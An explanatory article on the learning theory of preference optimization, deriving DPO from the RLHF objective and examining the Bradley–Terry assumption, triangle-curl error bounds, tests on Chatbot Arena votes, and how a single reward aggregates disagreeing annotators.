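# The Learning Theory of Preference Optimization: What Is Proved About DPO and RLHF

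## What are RLHF and DPO, and how is one derived from the other?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Judgements are useful because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

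Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are the two dominant methods. RLHF turns the comparisons into a numerical score and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra. Learning theorists, who study mathematically what a training procedure can recover from data, have since put much effort into examining the assumptions behind that algebra.

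### What a preference dataset contains

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response that somebody preferred and the response that they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record does not show how strongly, or whether the name or the caveat decided the choice.

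Developers collect these records in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts yielded many more than 33,000 comparisons. Because the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a theory of preference data has to treat each judgement as partly random.

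Theorists describe the language model as a policy π, which assigns each response y a probability π(y|x) given the prompt x. They usually treat the whole response as a single action, however many tokens it contains. The problem is then a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the action doesn't affect the next context. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) started from this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, an early theory of RLHF that appeared some months before DPO.

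Treating a whole response as one action, as the bandit view does, is a fairly mild simplification. Labellers judge finished responses, so no token has a reward of its own. Appending a token to a text also has an entirely predictable result, which is why Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this treatment reasonable. However, it creates an enormous number of actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, which is too many to sum over.

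The usual account of the randomness is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

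### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer has made way for one that returns a single number. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed judgements under the Bradley–Terry model:

reward-model loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here E is the average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on differences of scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so OpenAI's team chose a constant that gave answers written by the labellers an average score of zero.

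The second stage trains the policy against the fitted reward. Chasing the reward alone would be risky, since the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was fitted to. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is now over responses that π itself produces. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, meaning the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. "Reverse" refers to the order of the two policies. Song and colleagues point out that measuring reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy in training, whereas the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), needs samples only from the reference. Reverse KL is infinite for any policy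 that can produce a response to which the reference gives probability zero.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used for this second stage. It treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The reward model's score is given only at the final token, while a share of the KL penalty is applied at every token. These shares add up to the log-ratio for the whole response because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Token-level PPO therefore has the same objective as the bandit view.

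In each round, PPO samples responses, scores them, and estimates each token's advantage Â, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the critic, had predicted. It then adjusts the policy to increase the smaller of two quantities, f · Â and clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â, where f is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20% in one round does not increase this quantity further. PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average in their runs, and they argue that many of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models.

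PPO tries to maximise the objective but is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, whereas theorems about RLHF usually concern the exact maximiser. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known true reward, and plotted reward against KL divergence. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. No policy can beat the exact maximiser on that trade-off, so those PPO runs had not found it.

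### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts by solving the objective on paper. Fix a prompt and a reward r, and define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. With this definition the objective for the prompt rearranges into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

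The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximiser is π⋆. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This closed form was known before DPO.

The derivation first assumes that the policy class contains π⋆, since otherwise π could not be set equal to π⋆. It satisfies this assumption by allowing every possible distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular, meaning that it has a free parameter for every pair of prompt and response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are such pairs, so it may not be able to represent π⋆.

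For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

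The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The objective at this optimum is log Z, about 1.03. Keeping the reference policy would score 0.70, and always answering C would score 0.39 because the KL penalty would cancel most of the reward.

Next, Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

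r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This step is algebra, provided that the reference gives every response some probability. The optimal policy and the reference together determine the reward, except for the term β log Z(x), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the table, the log-ratios rise by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, as the rewards do, and adding log Z to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The implicit reward of a policy π is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which doesn't require the partition function.

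Z(x) is the sum over 10⁴⁷ responses that nobody can compute, and the Bradley–Terry model removes it. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the shared term cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π⋆(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

The second assumption is the Bradley–Terry model itself, which assumes that a single reward explains everyone's judgements. If preferences are cyclic, or if annotators want different things, no single reward fits and the equation does not hold. If the model does hold, using implicit rewards loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that any reward function can be replaced by an implicit reward that produces the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

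What remains is estimation. The trainable policy π takes the place of the unknown π⋆, and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

DPO loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model. In its gradient, each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight on each comparison is the probability, under the policy's current implicit reward, that the rejected response would be preferred. Rafailov and colleagues found that without such a weight the model could degenerate.

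The weights also determine where training should stop. In the example, people prefer C to A 88% of the time. At the optimum, each of those judgements has weight 0.12 and each of the 12% that favour A has weight 0.88, so the two groups push the model equally in opposite directions.

That balance requires judgements to appear in their true proportions, which is why the third assumption is unlimited data. A real dataset often holds only one judgement per pair, with no opposing judgement to balance it. The fourth assumption is that the data cover every relevant response. The loss constrains only the responses that appear in comparisons, so a response that never appears can end up with a probability that no evidence supports. When all four assumptions hold, minimising the DPO loss yields exactly the policy that maximises the RLHF objective.

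*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the further condition that the optimal policy must give preferred responses higher probability than rejected ones. The derivation never uses this condition. Even when it fails, the log-ratios differ by the right amounts, and under the four assumptions DPO still finds the RLHF optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues are right that the condition can fail. With β raised to 5 in the example, the optimum becomes roughly (0.43, 0.31, 0.26), so A, the response people like least, remains the most probable, because the reference favoured it and a higher β penalises departures from the reference more heavily. The paper's own example shows that both methods improve on the reference policy in relative terms but can leave its worst faults in place.

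DPO treats a response as a single action (the bandit view), whereas PPO works token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same DPO loss at the token level, so the loss does not depend on the bandit view. In this derivation, the expected future value of the prompt replaces the partition function, and it cancels in the same way because both responses start from the same prompt.

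### Offline and online training

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset. Developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, have people label them, and then minimise the loss. In practice, they often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from some other model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

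RLHF with PPO is online because the policy keeps generating new responses as it learns, and the reward model scores them. The human judgements may still be entirely offline. OpenAI's team could in principle alternate between training and collecting new comparisons, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models and some from models trained with PPO.

Both methods have the same optimum under the assumptions of the derivation, so this difference has no effect until one of those assumptions fails. DPO is derived from an objective with a reverse KL penalty, but offline training never samples from the policy, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

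### Why theorists took up the problem

In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared in May 2023. It took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research. DPO's loss fits in four lines of code. By 2026, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO had become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A university group that lacked the resources to run PPO on a large model could therefore test a theorem about DPO on a model of reasonable size.

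DPO minimises one explicit function of a policy and a dataset, whereas the outcome of a PPO run depends on the sampling, the critic, the clipping and the order of the updates. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as an ordinary classification problem, in which the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the judgement. Standard results about logistic loss then apply. If a predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by e, its accuracy in predicting preferences is at most √(2e) below the best achievable, so an excess of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. For DPO, a correct prediction means that training made the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. It does not guarantee that the model writes good answers. The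 same framework gives separate bounds on the errors due to preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model, a limited network and a finite sample.

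## Do preference judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model?

Preferences that run in a circle violate the Bradley–Terry model, but so do many preferences that put the responses in a perfectly clear order.

### The triangle condition

Let f(y₁, y₂) be the log-odds of people preferring y₁ to y₂ for a given prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, f(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂). Adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses therefore cancels every score:

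f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

Conversely, if the sum is zero around every triangle, one can pick any response y₀, score each response by its log-odds against y₀, and recover all the other log-odds as differences of those scores. The triangle condition is therefore equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, provided no probability is 0 or 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this condition to work by Good in 1955. It also gives an equivalent condition for independent judgements, that "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be as probable as the reverse cycle.

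Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each preference has odds of 9 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so people must prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. If they prefer A to C only 70% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but no scores can reproduce all three probabilities. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.85 = 3.55, and the model requires them to sum to zero.

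Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than transitivity but a looser one than the Bradley–Terry model. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. The observed 0.7 fails this test too. A figure of 0.95 would pass it and still violate the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone's model, an older rival that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, would require 0.995. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the Bradley–Terry restriction by counting free parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities for n responses, and the model has only n − 1 parameters to match them. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 parameters.

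Inattention alone is enough to break the condition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a chooser who sometimes tosses a coin and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry probabilities. Suppose that, without the coin, the chooser prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9, and therefore A to C with probability 0.988. If the coin decides one comparison in five, the first two probabilities fall to 0.82 and the third to 0.89. Under Bradley–Terry, two steps of 0.82 would require the third to be 0.95. The order of the responses is unchanged, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three probabilities.

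### What a comparison dataset determines

A set of comparisons carries information about preferences whether or not any scores lie behind it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this information the conditional preference distribution. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it is the share of their comparisons that y won:

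ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a record consists of prompt x, winner y and loser y′. ω is undefined for a pair that never appears in the data.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce ω whenever the winner and the loser are independent draws given the prompt. If winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers from a distribution p₋, the odds of y beating y′ are

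[p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)] ÷ [p₊(y′|x) / p₋(y′|x)]

This has the Bradley–Terry form, with the score r(x, y) = log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)). Conversely, if scores can reproduce ω, some dataset of independent draws has the same ω, but the draws in the actual dataset need not be independent.

A developer can arrange independence by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers. The Bradley–Terry model then holds by construction, though the score measures only how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being more suspicious of the Bradley–Terry model when each winner is an edited version of its loser. The model may still hold in that case, because independence is sufficient but not necessary. They acknowledge that testing for independence in high-dimensional preference data may be difficult.

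Many preference datasets cannot be used to refute the Bradley–Terry model on any single prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a response typically appears in just one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons between them. The model restricts the preference probabilities only when at least three responses are compared with one another. With two, some pair of scores fits any probability between 0 and 1. A reward network that scores many prompts with the same weights may still fit badly, but the cause could be the network rather than the Bradley–Terry model.

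### What a fit recovers when the model is wrong

The second main result of Pukdee and colleagues concerns the loss that reward modelling minimises. They show that it equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

the average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ Bradley–Terry probability)

where each KL divergence is between two coin tosses, one with the true preference probability and one with the fitted probability. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, a projection in which each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compare it. This is a statement about unlimited data and an exact minimiser.

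If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the network can represent the right scores, these weights do not affect the fitted probabilities on compared pairs, because the divergence can be zero for every pair at once. Otherwise the fit has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. The table shows this trade-off for the example above, where the true probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 and B is compared with C as often as with A. The last column assumes that DPO reaches its minimum with β = 1.

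| A–C comparisons for each A–B comparison | Fitted probability, A over B | Fitted probability, A over C | Factor by which DPO raises A's odds against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 2.7 |

The people and their preferences are the same in every row. Two developers who hired the same annotators but paired the responses differently would train quite different policies, and the policies would still differ if each developer collected more data in the same proportions as before.

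Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data with 16 prompts and 16 responses. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores fitted them exactly but the closest scores stayed the same, and then trained networks on each version. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered preferences and from 0.24 to 0.10 on the originals. The mean error in the predicted probabilities fell to 0.028 on the originals, but only to 0.066 on the altered preferences.

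### Triangle-curl and the limit on DPO's loss

Wills and colleagues use triangle-curl to measure how badly preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. The curl of three responses is the left-hand side of the triangle condition. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) used this quantity to separate local inconsistencies from a global ranking. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when the model holds, apart from cases of probability zero.

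The theorem requires log-odds with a finite mean square, which excludes unanimous preferences. It also requires that swapping the two responses simply swaps their probabilities, so annotators cannot favour whichever response they see first. Under these assumptions, Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss, meaning the gap between the best DPO loss within a class of scores and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve:

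excess loss ≤ (1/8) × approximation error + (1/24) × triangle-curl

The approximation error is the mean squared difference between the score gaps that the network can produce and those of an ideal score, which is a response's average log-odds against a random alternative. If the true and fitted probabilities all stay between δ and 1 − δ, there is a lower bound as well:

excess loss ≥ (δ²/6) × triangle-curl

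In the running example, suppose the three responses are equally likely to appear. Three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time, so triangle-curl is 2/9 × 3.55², or about 2.8. With δ at 0.1, the bounds place the excess loss between 0.005 and 0.117, and a direct calculation gives 0.065. The upper bound is 25 times the lower bound here and would be 2,500 times the lower bound with δ at 0.01, so the lower bound proves that some excess loss is unavoidable but gives a poor estimate of how much.

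A larger network can reduce the approximation error. For networks built from ReLU units, a standard type, Wills and colleagues prove that this error can be made arbitrarily small if the ideal score is smooth enough. Triangle-curl does not shrink with network size because it is a property of the preferences. If a network scores each response separately and then subtracts, its predictions must cancel around every triangle. Getting below the error floor would require a predictor that takes both responses as input together, but that predictor would not supply the single reward from which the DPO policy follows. With finite data there is also an estimation error, which a larger network can make worse.

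The square-root bound in the previous section limits how much accuracy DPO can lose in predicting preferences for a given excess loss. In the example, it allows a drop of up to 36 percentage points, but the fitted model in the table's middle row orders all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee better text either, since it depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gave the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, and the trained policy gives them 0.2% and 1%. The ratio of preferred to rejected has doubled, so the pair counts as correct. But the rejected response is still five times as likely as the preferred one, and 9.8 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, whose quality can't be judged from this pair.

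### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward modelling without relying on the model to get the probabilities right. They first derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead. They then argue that the choice of distribution hardly matters, because a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them as the true utility does. They call this order consistency. One can pursue it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, or by training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison and using the log-odds as the reward.

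Their assumption about annotators is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of a correct judgement can follow any increasing function of the gap in utility, with values between 0.5 and 1. The inattentive chooser described earlier satisfies this. But the assumption does imply strong stochastic transitivity, and without that a Bradley–Terry fit can get even a clear order wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, so that A beats both others. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fit ranks responses by total wins. B averages 1.3 wins per round of three comparisons and A averages 1.2, so the fit puts B first and gives A only a 46% chance of beating B.

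A Bradley–Terry fit can also rank groups of responses wrongly by average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups, in which a weighted average of the true log-odds favours the first group but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives that group the lower mean reward.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotations will mostly agree with the true order. But the theorem applies only when agreement with the annotations exceeds 85%, and noisy data can make that impossible. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did, no predictor can match a randomly chosen annotator more than about 84% of the time. The argument that order is what matters doesn't depend on this theorem, but the theorem does little to show that a reward model trained on such data gets the order right.

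The defence also depends on how developers use the reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples requires only the order of the rewards. For RLHF with a KL penalty, and for DPO, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, because the optimal policy reweights each response by the exponential of its reward. In the previous section's example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gave response C an optimal probability of 53%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have the same order but would give C more than 99.9%.

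### Tests on real judgements

Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model requires repeated judgements of the same pairs. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test of whether any set of scores, passed through a given curve, could have produced the observed comparisons. With n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk).

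Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that rejecting the Bradley–Terry model would not show that people's preferences are cyclic. Preferences split into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part, and they are transitive unless the cyclic part dominates. In the 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 example, the scores contribute log-odds of 1.01 for A over B, 1.01 for B over C and 2.03 for A over C. The cyclic part adds 1.18 to each of the first two and subtracts 1.18 from the third. This lowers the log-odds of A over C to 0.85, so A is still preferred to C.

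Observed cycles also do not refute the Bradley–Terry model by themselves, because the model describes noisy choices. Three equally good responses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time when each pair is compared once. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often language models judging long answers violated transitivity: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Without repeated judgements, it is hard to tell whether such violations reflect inconsistent preferences or noise. The figures also describe automated judges rather than people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) provides even weaker evidence about human choices, because it constructed the cycles in its dataset by comparing A with B on one quality, such as honesty, and B with C on another, such as helpfulness.

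The largest test on human votes uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between anonymous answers from two language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Bradley–Terry gives each language model one score, so the odds from direct votes between two models should match the odds implied by their results against shared opponents. They did for unrelated models, where the slope of the direct log-odds on the implied log-odds was 0.99. For different versions of the same model, the slope was 1.28. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while other results implied 60.3%.

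Bakshi and colleagues then fitted a model in which the effect of a score difference on the vote could vary with the relation between the two models being compared. The main analysis used 1.14 million votes and left out ties because they were a complication.

| Relation between the two models | Sharpness relative to unrelated models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
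| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Counting every tie lowered the multiplier for versions to 1.21 but barely changed the other two. A later set of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, these multipliers were inconsistent with equal sharpness (p = 0.004), though the sample was too small to estimate each one precisely.

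Choice theorists had predicted this pattern by the 1960s. When two options are nearly the same, voters compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. Consistent with this, sharpness rose with the similarity of the two models' wording. Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out that the pattern instead comes from pooling voters who want different things. Correcting for the misfit barely changed the ranking, and the new leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original. Sun and colleagues' view that a ranking can be right even when the probability model is wrong therefore seems correct, at least for Chatbot Arena.

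These votes test one score per language model, averaged over prompts, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. The result may still carry over, because preference datasets often pair two samples from the same policy, which are near-copies. DPO with a single β would then give inaccurate reward gaps between them. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that judgements between two samples from one policy were 1.17 times as sharp as the rest, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. The effect did not hold up in the training portion of that dataset alone, so they consider the question unresolved.

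## What does a single reward learn from people who disagree?

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, their pooled judgements usually violate it, because annotators score the same responses differently. A reward model gives each response only one score, so fitting it to the pooled judgements resolves these disagreements by some rule. Theorists have identified this rule, which developers rarely choose.

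### How pooling breaks the model

Suppose 60% of annotators favour response A over response B by 2 units of log-odds, and 40% favour B over A by 6. The first group picks A in 88% of comparisons and the second in 0.2%, so A wins about 53% overall. Yet B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units. Comparisons barely reflect how much stronger the second group's preference is, because the sigmoid curve flattens as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 2 to 6 raises the favoured response's chance of being picked only from 88% to 99.8%.

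With two responses, some pair of scores still fits the 53% exactly. We can add a third response, C, a compromise that both groups place halfway between A and B.

| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

In the pooled judgements, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 54% of the time, and C beats A 54% of the time, although neither group has cyclic preferences. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who found that majority votes can produce one. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.46, so the pooled judgements violate the triangle condition. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that any longer Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triangles is enough to tell whether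 a cycle exists.

Pooled preferences can also violate the model without forming a cycle. For example, the inattentive chooser in the previous section, who tossed a coin one time in five, produces the same data as a population in which one person in five is indifferent.

### The fitted reward ranks responses by win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was told to apply. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives an equivalent ranking. The theorem assumes that the data are unlimited and compare every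 pair equally often, and that each response's score can be fitted independently.

The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum of the loss. For every response y, the fitted win probabilities must add up to the true ones:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y beats y′), summing over all other responses y′

The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so a response with more total wins must have a higher score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version of this result for data in which the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, the link with the Borda count no longer holds.

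When the data contain only A and B, the fitted reward ranks A first. When C is added and all pairs are compared equally often, the average win rates are 49.4% for A, 50.6% for B and 50.0% for C. The fitted reward now ranks B first and A last, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. The information would bother them only slightly and would greatly help the minority who need it, but the majority's preference prevails in the comparisons. If the developer had asked for numerical ratings instead and fitted them by least squares, the learned reward would have been average utility.

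Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order and the average-utility order agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. But in general, no algorithm can recover the average-utility order from comparisons, even with unlimited judgements of every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving weight to strong feelings is not always desirable. The Borda count has another weakness: annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in elections.

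To look for hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had each model score a safe and a harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

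The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response. When responses were ranked by the low end of that range, the better of two variants scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with the earlier 25.1%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without ranking by the low end, the same variant scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so modelling the disagreement did not help by itself. The experiment tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

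### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))), where s is the choice sharpness, which the paper calls β. If users choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, s is about 4.6.

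A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and unlimited data. Dividing the utilities of A and B by 6 puts them on this scale with s = 6. Their averages become 0.2 and 0.4, so a method that always answers A achieves half the average utility of one that always answers B.

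Some loss is unavoidable if each user judges only one pair. Take s = 4.6, and suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so every comparison is a coin toss and no amount of data reveals which response is special. Its average utility is 0.023, however, and the others' is just under 0.01. If there are many responses, any method will almost certainly miss the special one and lose a factor of about 2.3. The general lower bound is

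distortion ≥ (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is close to s/2 when s is large. This factor measures how far the sigmoid is from a straight line. If it were straight, win rates would reveal differences in average utility exactly. When users judge several pairs each, an elaborate method might find the special response from correlations within one user's answers. The bound still applies to any method that avoids favouring a response which loses to every other, as RLHF does when it has no KL limit.

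Without a KL penalty, RLHF always produces the response with the highest fitted reward. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, that response is the Borda winner, and the distortion lies between about s and s²/4 for large s. At s = 4.6, the exact formulas give 3.1 to 5.5. DPO has the same distortion because, with an unrestricted policy, it has the same optimum as RLHF.

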